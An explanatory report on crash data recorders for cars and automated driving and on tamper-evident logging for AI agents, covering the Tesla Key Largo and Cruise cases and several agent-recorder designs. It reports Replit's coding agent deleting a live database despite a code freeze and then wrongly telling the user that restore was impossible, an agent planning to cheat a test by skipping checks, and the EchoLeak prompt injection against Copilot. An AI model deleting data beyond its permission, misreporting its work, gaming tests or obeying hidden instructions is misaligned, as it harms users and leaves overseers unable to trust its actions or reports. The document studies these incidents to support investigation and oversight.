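An EDR continually overwrites the last few seconds of data and saves them only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires. It keeps the car's speed and the use of the accelerator and brake before the crash, whether the driver wore a seat belt, when the airbags fired, and how abruptly the car slowed. If an airbag fired, the recorder locks the data so that a later event cannot overwrite them, a protection that the voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lacked.

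This trigger works well when a car hits another car or a wall, but poorly when it hits a person. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* hits a pedestrian of mass *m* and carries them along, it loses

*v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

A car can kill a pedestrian without its EDR saving anything, because the impact may slow the car too little to trigger the recorder. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by about 1.7 km/h. It would have to be travelling at about 237 km/h to lose the 8 km/h needed to trigger a recording. Hard braking does not trigger one either, since it slows the car by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds.

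The recorder also covers a very short time. Part 563 has required five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. At 60 mph a car travels 134 metres in five seconds and 536 metres in 20, so the longer record would often include the approach to a junction and the driver's first reaction.

Few cars have to meet the new requirement yet. Two industry bodies and the manufacturer FCA US asked NHTSA to reconsider, and in late 2025 it proposed moving the deadline from September 2027 to September 2028. The final rule came out on 18 May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* (2026). The requirement applies to a quarter of a manufacturer's vehicles in the year from September 2028, half in the second year, three quarters in the third and all of them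 from September 2031, according to *USA*, by the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations, but the United States does not. The UN's EDR rule, Regulation 160, resembles Part 563 but adds a trigger for devices that protect pedestrians, such as a bonnet that springs up on impact. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the data recorded under the rule leave out the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators need other evidence to tell which crash a record belongs to.

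The EDR was designed for cars that people drive. For automated driving, UN rules require a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It first appeared in Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The lane-keeping system may switch on only if the DSSAD is working, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines. If the DSSAD fails during the drive, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over.

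A newer draft, Regulation 185, covers automated driving in vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it in June 2026. It requires a data storage system, audited safety management and monitoring of vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will be treated as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot come into force before the end of January 2027.

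A parallel "global technical regulation" is open to countries outside that system, including the United States. Each country must still decide whether to adopt it into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Main contents | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, current | Sudden change of speed, or airbag | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belt, airbags | 5 seconds before |
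| US Part 563, from 2028 | The same | The same | 20 seconds before |
| UN Regulation 160 | The same, or a pedestrian-protection device | Similar, without date, place or driver | 5 seconds before |
| UN Regulation 157 | System switches on or off, asks driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre | The event, its time and sometimes a reason | One entry per event |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Similar events, and collisions | The events, plus the car's motion, sensor information and images | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after |

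The DSSAD mainly records who or what was driving. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN experts who developed it agreed that its main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and that liability was secondary.

Suppose a car on a motorway runs into a stationary lorry. Its DSSAD might record that the automated driving system was on, asked the driver to take over at 14:31:05, and switched off at 14:31:12 when the driver took the wheel, two seconds before the collision. Investigators could establish from this that the driver had seven seconds' notice and was in control at impact, but not why the system hadn't slowed the car during those seven seconds.

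The additions in Regulation 185 would narrow this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for measurements of the car's motion and sensor information around a collision, and a later amendment made images mandatory. Seven seconds of images would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software misread Elaine Herzberg. In February 2026 the experts also approved definitions for "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A list of detected objects could show investigators whether the software had detected the lorry. To explain why the car kept going, they would also need the software's predictions and the rules it applied to them. The NTSB found both in Uber's own log.

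The same experts had not settled whether the storage must survive a fire, as flight recorders have had to do for decades. SAE International, an engineering society, gives a good reason to make the storage tough. Its *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) says that with no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision.

### The missing data from Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at around 60 mph, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon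 Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

Within about three minutes, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video, messages between the car's computers and EDR data, according to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcripts. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car deleted its own copy. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's conduct in the case, but Philip Koopman, an independent engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same general process. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), he said that a Tesla "phones home" after a crash with data such as whether Autopilot was on.

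Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and their lawyers spent years asking for the snapshot, which Tesla repeatedly denied having. In 2024, while preparing to go to trial without it, the lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them in storage. They then hired a hacker called greentheonly, who was known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas.

Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, and the hacker strongly objected. When a computer deletes a file, it usually removes only the entry that records where the file is and marks the space as free. The contents stay in memory until the computer overwrites them, which it may do as soon as someone switches it on. The safer method is to copy the whole memory, including the space marked as free, and search the copy.

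The lawyers watched him do this in a Starbucks near Miami airport. He found the data within minutes, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to a report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

The plaintiffs' reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted the data from the car after the crash (Bolado, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*, 2025). Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there (Michigan Public, 2025). The deletion is weak evidence of a cover-up, because a car has limited memory and the data were deleted within minutes, almost certainly automatically. Tesla's denials that it had the data are harder to excuse, because it had designed the upload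 and could have searched its own servers. Still, a large company can lose track of a file, and nothing recovered from the car could show whether Tesla's staff knew they had it.

### What the snapshot added

The hacker turned the data into an annotated video of what Autopilot detected before the crash. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, the video shows Autopilot plotting a path straight through the Tahoe, which was parked beyond reflectors and signs marking the end of the road. The plaintiffs could use this to argue that Autopilot failed at a junction it should have recognised.

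Tesla blamed McGee. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, and was looking for his phone. An EDR stores the car's speed and accelerator position, which support this account, but nothing about the path Autopilot had planned. If the EDR data had been the only record to survive, the crash would have looked much more like the driver's fault alone.

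Both accounts could be true, and the jury seems to have thought so. On 1 August 2025 it held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The snapshot could not settle some of what the jury had to decide, such as whether McGee would have watched the road if Tesla had described Autopilot more modestly or had stopped it working on roads like that one.

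Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. The data may have hurt Tesla as evidence about both Autopilot and the company's candour. Tesla's own lawyer called the snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information", and if the company believed that, it had good reason to find the file in 2019.

Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back car safety. At the end of August 2025 it asked the court to throw the verdict out, and the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026.

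### Cruise's video

In San Francisco, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had the recording from the start, and the dispute was over what it told regulators. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

According to Cruise, the taxi moved because its software had classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one. The software was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, which is sensible when the collision is minor. As in Tempe, it applied a rule to a situation it had misclassified. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data, found that the woman's legs remained visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified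 or tracked them as part of a person. Investigators needed both the video and the software's log to establish this, because the video alone could not show how the software had interpreted the scene.

An EDR might well have saved no data, because by the calculation above, hitting a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h would slow a two-tonne car by only about 1 km/h.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate its conduct. The staff at the meetings planned to play a 45-second video that combined nine views and included the dragging (SiliconANGLE, 2024), but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024). Cruise also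 gave journalists an incomplete version.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the video it saw left out the dragging and that Cruise did not disclose the taxi's second movement, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the report. The law firm found that Cruise had not intentionally misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It blamed technical trouble, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Its findings call for some caution because it was working for Cruise, although it severely criticised the company's leaders. The faulty connection explains why officials may have missed part of the video, but not why so many people who knew about the dragging failed to mention it.

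Regulators and prosecutors took a harder line:

| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 fine, November 2024 |

Cruise first offered the utilities commission $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). In its agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more lenient finding. The fines were small for a company of GM's size, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise paused its service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

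### Aircraft investigators and car makers

After an air accident, ICAO's rules give the investigator in charge unhampered access to the recorders and unrestricted control over them. If a country lacks the equipment to read a damaged recorder, it can ask another country's investigators for help, as South Korea did when it sent Jeju Air's damaged flight data recorder to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. The aircraft's manufacturer usually helps interpret the data, but it does not decide whether investigators receive them.

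No single rule covers the custody of a car's records:

| | Airliner's recorders | Car's EDR | Car's other logs and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to store | Regulators | Regulators, if the car has one | Mostly the manufacturer |
| Who controls the data after a crash | State investigators | The car's owner or lessee, in the US | Often the manufacturer, on its servers |
| Who can decode them | Investigators' laboratories | Anyone with the right tool and legal permission | The manufacturer, and a few outside experts |

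In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 made EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. Part 563 also requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the EDR commercially available. But these protections cover only the EDR, so they did not apply to the Key Largo snapshot, Cruise's video or Uber's log.

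The number of crashes explains part of the difference. Crashes on American roads kill around 40,000 people a year, and the NTSB investigates only a handful of these crashes. Local police handle most of the others, and few police forces have anyone who can decode a driving system's log. The police may not know what data to ask for. A lawyer can demand "all data from the crash", but if the company says it has none, the lawyer has to accept that unless someone can prove otherwise.

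Privacy is one of the three main reasons car makers give for keeping control of a car's data. It is a serious concern, since the cameras film passers-by and the logs show where people go. But manufacturers do not always keep this material private. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars. In the Key Largo case, the victims themselves wanted the data.

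Makers also worry about security, because a connection that lets outsiders read a car's computers might let criminals alter them. Designers can address much of this concern with a port that only sends data out, like the one-way link in the draft standard for the ethical black box.

The third reason, trade secrets, is stronger. A detailed log of labels, predictions and rejected paths would be useful to a competitor, and AI developers have a similar reason to guard their agents' records. Trade secrecy justifies limits on who may see a log, which courts already impose with confidentiality orders, but not letting the manufacturer decide whether the log exists.

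Some proposals would give outsiders direct access to a car's data. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that cars with automated controls record a standard set of data and make it readily available to federal investigators and regulators. UN guidance would require the stored data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. An investigator could then read the DSSAD without asking the manufacturer for special equipment. The UN guidance would not have helped with a crash like the one in Key Largo, even in a country that applied it, because Autopilot requires human supervision and so falls outside the rules for automated driving.

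Britain has gone further towards the aviation model. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, can demand evidence from companies, and do not assign blame or liability. Inspectors with those powers could have required Cruise to hand over the full video instead of relying on a meeting where the connection was bad.

A cheaper measure would help in the many crashes that no inspector attends. Whenever a car uploads crash data, it could keep a short receipt that the owner and police can read, listing each file, its size and the time the server confirmed receiving it. The receipt would contain no pictures or trade secrets. With one, Florida's police could have asked Tesla for the Key Largo snapshot by name in 2019.

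## Recorders designed for AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though he had told it to change nothing without permission. He got the data back, but neither he nor anyone outside Replit could establish why the agent had deleted it.

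### What investigators would need to know

The public evidence is mostly Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's replies. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reprints a press report that follows his posts day by day, but it contains no log of the agent's commands. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent's replies included the phrase "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent blamed empty results from its database queries.

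These replies are weak evidence. A language model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, and Lemkin had already accused the agent in his question of deleting the database without permission. Investigators could use a log to check whether the queries really came back empty, but not to confirm that the software panicked. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Replit's rollback feature restored it, and The Stack pointed out that the company's documentation already described rollback as covering databases.

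Someone investigating the deletion would want answers to these questions:

- Which command deleted the data, when did it run, and which database did it name?
- What had the model read just before, and did that still include the freeze instruction?
- Did any software check the command, and did anyone approve it?
- What access did the agent have, and who had given it?
- Which versions of the model, its instructions and its tools were running?
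- Why did the agent run the command?

The question about the freeze instruction matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software may shorten or drop old messages during a long session. This session had lasted more than 100 hours, according to SaaStr.

Restoring the data could have removed evidence. According to the documentation The Stack quotes, a rollback discards later changes to both the database and the conversation with the agent. Replit may have kept another copy, but a careful investigator would copy everything first, as the hacker did in the Key Largo case.

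Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reported. The company had already started to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Until then, customers had used the same database for both. Like the new Pitot probes after Air France 447, this fix was sensible whatever the agent's reason for the command.

### Three kinds of cause

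Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework for investigating such cases. They borrowed from aviation, where investigators classify causes at several levels, from a pilot's slip up to the habits of an airline. For agents they separate three kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | Possible example in the Replit case | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
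| System: training, standing instructions, scaffolding | The software dropped the freeze instruction from the model's input | Logs of each software component; record of recent changes |
| Contextual: the task, the tools, the available information | The agent's tools could reach the live database | User's messages; tool permissions; state of the database before and after |
| Cognitive error: in observation, understanding, decision or execution | The model treated the freeze as covering code but not data | Written reasoning; outputs and actions |

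Scaffolding is the ordinary code that assembles a model's input and carries out its tool calls. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in the agent's behaviour, and they don't assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

The framework is useful mainly because it keeps investigators from stopping at the model's mistake. A cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but system and contextual causes lead to it. If Replit's agent had misunderstood the freeze but had access only to test data, Lemkin would have lost nothing important.

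Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot. Attackers could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data to them without the user doing anything. Public reports describe the attack but don't include Copilot's logs, so investigators cannot tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Microsoft would probably need a different fix for each failure.

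Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep three kinds of material for investigating incidents. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. System documentation identifies the exact version and settings and lists recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what it returned, and any errors. In serious cases, investigators should also get access to the system itself so that they can rerun the incident.

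Their table of evidence marks written reasoning and actions as useful for finding cognitive errors but, oddly, not the user's messages. Investigators who wanted to argue that Replit's agent overlooked the freeze instruction would first have to show that it was in the agent's input.

### The eight fields

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that intercepts each tool call and stores it as an event with eight fields. The Replit deletion is the first of three scenarios they designed it for. Since nobody has published the real log, the entries on the right are invented:

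| Field | What it stores | Possible entry for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed | Delete every row of the table "executives" |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked it, with their verdicts | No rule applied |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | None |
| Execution | The command that actually ran | The same command |
| Effects | The result, change or error | 1,206 rows deleted |
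| Context provenance | Sources and earlier results used; the environment | Earlier query returned no rows; "development" |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent and its tools | Agent 2.1; database tool 1.4 |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, with what authority | None |

The records of intent and execution can be compared like an FDR's readings of the pilots' controls and the surfaces they move. If the model had proposed deleting one row and the command had deleted them all, investigators would look for a fault in the scaffolding. Here the proposal and the command match, so the fault came earlier.

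The entry "No rule applied" would also show them that the freeze existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and that no software enforced it. An environment labelled "development" next to 1,206 lost customer records would lead them to the shared database fairly quickly.

The recorder would leave two of the questions unanswered. Its fields store the action and any checks on it, but not everything the agent had permission to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, treats permissions as a separate item that a log may or may not include. The recorder also omits the model's reasoning by design.

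### Why a changed entry is detectable

The draft standard for the ethical black box protects each record with a checksum, but anyone who alters a record can recalculate its checksum. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a hash chain, which makes alterations much harder to hide.

A hash function turns a piece of data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

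*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry, *h*ᵢ its fingerprint and *H* the hash function. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that *H* multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of rows in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 7:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query returns 0 rows | 31 × 7 + 0 = 217 | 217 |
| 2. Command deletes 1,206 rows | 31 × 217 + 1,206 = 7,933 | 933 |
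| 3. Query returns 4 rows | 31 × 933 + 4 = 28,927 | 927 |

If someone later changes the second entry to "deletes 6 rows", its fingerprint becomes 733. The third entry still lists the previous fingerprint as 933, so anyone who repeats the sums finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the third fingerprint, which becomes 727, and then every later one.

The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing 1,206 to 206 leaves the fingerprint at 933. The recorder uses SHA-256, a standard function with 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and no one knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint as a given one.

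A forger who controls the whole log can still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, and the result will be consistent. Only someone who had kept the old final fingerprint, 927, could tell that the new one, 727, was wrong. The company that runs the agent usually controls the log, so someone else needs a copy of the final fingerprint.

### Merkle trees and public anchors

The recorder publishes one fingerprint for every batch of 100 events. It calculates this fingerprint with a Merkle tree, which combines the events' individual fingerprints in pairs. For four events A, B, C and D, it hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes the two results into a single "root", which changes if any event changes.

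The tree also lets a company prove that one event belongs to a batch without showing the others. To prove that C is in the batch, the company supplies C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The checker recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. For a batch of 100 events, the proof needs only seven fingerprints, because each step up the tree halves the number of fingerprints left to combine.

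The recorder combines each root with the previous batch's, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. It then writes the 32-byte result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and no single company can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this anchoring. If Replit and Lemkin disagreed about the log, either could check it against the anchor without trusting the other.

Anchoring costs more on some blockchains than on others. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

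Few companies need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's own audits, and that two companies can use a timestamping service they both trust. A blockchain is worth using when the parties have no timestamping service they both trust, which is most likely when one company's agent has harmed a stranger.

### What the tests found

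The full recorder took about 48 microseconds to process a typical event, so a tool call that takes a tenth of a second would take about 0.05% longer. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to close a batch and sign its anchor. Each event used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log, so an agent that acted once a second would fill about 44 MB a day. This small total excludes the documents the agent reads. The recorder stores only their fingerprints, so someone would also have to keep the documents for investigators.

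To test the protection against tampering, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 detected | All | All |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 detected | All | All |
| Swap two events | All | All | All |
| Write a second, different history | None | None | All |

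The chain by itself missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's fingerprint. There were no false alarms. These results are sound but unsurprising, since they follow from the mathematics. The test mainly shows that the software works as intended.

The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the policy field returned only that event. The comparison is limited evidence because the researchers wrote the logs, the questions and the crude text search themselves.

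Researchers who work with real transcripts do run into the problem. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues looked for agents' refusals to continue a security exercise. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed refusals that used other words. Separate fields would not have helped, because a refusal is free text that investigators or another model have to read.

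Most tests of the Agent Flight Recorder used streams of events generated by a program. The only data from real agents were 38 events from five coding tasks, used to check speed and storage, and none of them involved a human approval or a second agent. Nobody outside the project has yet used the recorder to investigate a real incident, so there is less evidence that it helps investigators than there is for the EBB, which was at least tested in staged accidents.

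### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. If the agent acts through a route the recorder doesn't monitor, the log has no entry for the action and still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

They also do not guarantee entries written after an intruder takes over the computer that runs the recorder, because the intruder can then invent events that the recorder will hash and anchor like any others. Entries already anchored stay safe. With one event a second and batches of 100, the intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds before the takeover. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds, at an estimated cost of $22.95 per 100,000 events.

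Ordinary faults can also lose entries. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer $450. Its control software allows the refund, and then the database holding the log crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. The chain is shorter, but every remaining link is correct, so an auditor sees nothing wrong.

Shaw tested this with software that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. In one setting, the database confirmed each entry before safely writing it to disk. Five crashes lost seven decisions in total, and every chain still passed its check. Shaw's own design answers the agent only after the decision is safely stored. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and almost 156,000 requests, it lost none of the decisions it had returned. Shaw did not test a power failure.

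With this approach, each customer's agents could make only about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used before delays grew. Under the strict setting, an agent also has to stop working if the log fails. A company that cares more about uptime may prefer to let the agent carry on unrecorded. UN rules already require the strict option for automated lane-keeping systems, which may switch on only if their recorder works. That option seems right for agents that can move money or delete data, but excessive for one that summarises news.

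A strict log can also contain too much. In Shaw's tests, the log included 287 requests for which the client never received an answer, so investigators can't assume that a permitted action took place.

For both problems, investigators need a second record that the agent's software didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical law firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one email went to a newspaper. The mail server's log confirms that the email was sent, but the separate system that issues approvals has no approval for it. The agent's log alone would have made the firm's claim look true. In the Replit case, the database's log of commands, if it kept one, could have served the same purpose.

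*HANSARD* (2026) describes a design with independent loggers at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegated tasks. Each logger numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. The numbering cannot reveal activity on a route that has no logger.

### Whether to log the chain of thought

Designers disagree most about the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it is among the few kinds of evidence relevant to all three kinds of cause. They cite an OpenAI agent that planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of documents it had read. *AgentTrace*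 (2026) describes a logging system that stores the agent's deliberations, its actions and their context.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out reasoning text because, they argue, it varies between providers and versions of a model. They also cite concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and note that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The format of the text a model produces may change from one model to the next, which makes incidents hard to compare. That is a poor reason to discard the text, because an investigator with one incident needs only what the model produced that day. A recorder can hash the text as easily as a command.

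The privacy argument against storing reasoning is stronger, but encryption could address it. Reasoning may repeat a user's private details or include speculation about them. The commands and results that the Agent Flight Recorder already stores can be just as private, and it protects them by encrypting each event separately.

The contractual objection is much harder to answer, since a company cannot lawfully keep what its supplier forbids it to keep. Providers have a commercial reason for the ban, because competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models. As a compromise, the provider could store the text and give the customer a fingerprint of it to include in the customer's log. Investigators could then get the text from the provider and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. However, the provider might itself be at fault, and it could lose the text or deny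 having it, as Tesla did with its crash snapshot.

In the Replit case, the reasoning could have been the best available evidence about why the agent ran the command. If it contained "the freeze covers code, so I can reset the data", investigators would have a specific misunderstanding to test. If it didn't mention the freeze, they would first check whether the instruction had dropped out of the model's input. Either would be better evidence than the apology Lemkin got, because the model would have written the reasoning before the deletion and not in response to an angry customer. The reasoning might still be inaccurate, so investigators would have to check it against other evidence. A company that can lawfully keep the reasoning should probably do so, under tighter access than the rest of the log.

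### Structured reasoning and replay

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a middle course. Their Agent Execution Record has the agent fill in three fields at every step: why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changed its plan. Their running example is an agent at a cloud company that investigates why users can't connect to a database. At one step the record might read:

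| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Check whether the service that accepts connections is running |
| Observation | It is down on the third server, which explains the failures |
| Inference | Drop the original plan and investigate that server |

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct these fields afterwards. An agent might check the service because it is working through a list, or because it noticed a code in the error message. The command and its result would be the same in both cases. With these fields recorded, a company could also ask questions across thousands of runs, such as how often the agent changes its plan after the first step.

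The weakness is that the agent writes its own account. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may rationalise, or fill the fields with plausible text that means little, much as a designer could fill the EBB's reason field with "normal operation". They compare the record to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor can later answer questions from memory, while an agent can only generate another account from whatever text it has.

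They therefore add three loggers outside the agent's control, which capture its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. A program compares these records with the agent's account and scores each run on how well they match. In their own deployment, an agent reported searching a data region in Montreal when its command had named Ashburn. The comparison can catch that kind of error, but it can't show whether the stated reason for the search was true.

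*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder built for replay. It captures the traffic between the agent, the model and the tools, and saves each run as a folder of files sealed with a signature and a timestamp. In a "mocked" replay, the tools return their recorded results instead of acting again. With such a recording, an investigator could rerun Replit's agent up to the deletion without deleting anything.

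A mocked replay works only while the agent repeats its original steps. If the agent sends a different query, the recording contains no response to return, and NovaFabric stops with an error. This is safer than inventing a response, but it limits "what if" tests. For example, someone who added a clearer freeze instruction might see the agent choose a different command but could not find out what would have happened next. Replaying the model itself is harder because providers change their models, so running the agent again may amount to a new experiment.

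The three designs suit different disputes:

| Design | Reasoning | Replay | Protection against a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Left out | Not a goal | Hash chain and public anchor |
| Agent Execution Record | Three fields that the agent fills in | With recorded tool results | Comparison with outside loggers |
| NovaFabric | Any that the captured traffic contains | With recorded tool results | Signature, timestamp and log |

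If Lemkin suspected Replit of editing the log, he would want the first. Replit's engineers would find the other two more useful. A company could combine all three. The evidence for them comes mainly from the people who built them. Vispute and Kadam's results are preliminary, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report contains no new experiments.

By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if the recorder fails, the opposite of Shaw's choice. Losing a recording is usually acceptable when a developer is hunting a bug, but usually not when a bank has to explain a payment.

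### How long to keep the records

If a company deletes a log too soon, the evidence is lost, as it is with a short cockpit recording loop. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Lemkin noticed his missing database almost at once, but a firm whose agent entered the wrong bank details for a supplier in January might not find out until it closed its books in March, when Anthropic's default copy would be gone.

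Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep an agent's records for a standard period and extend it when someone reports an incident. They recommend longer periods for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or come across material on weapons. This is sensible because the delay before anyone notices an error varies much more for agents than for aircraft.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and its Articles 19 and 26 will require companies to keep those logs for at least six months. According to Zhao, the recording duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not have required a log of the Replit deletion.

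Longer storage is worse for privacy. An agent's transcript may contain a user's emails, medical questions and passwords, as well as details of people who never used the agent. For example, any query that displayed the executives' records in Lemkin's database would have copied those records into the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and having developers keep the full versions for investigators who ask.

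The Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the rest. That works if the company cooperates and the auditor agrees to the limit. A court could instead order the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, which unlocks every event in it.

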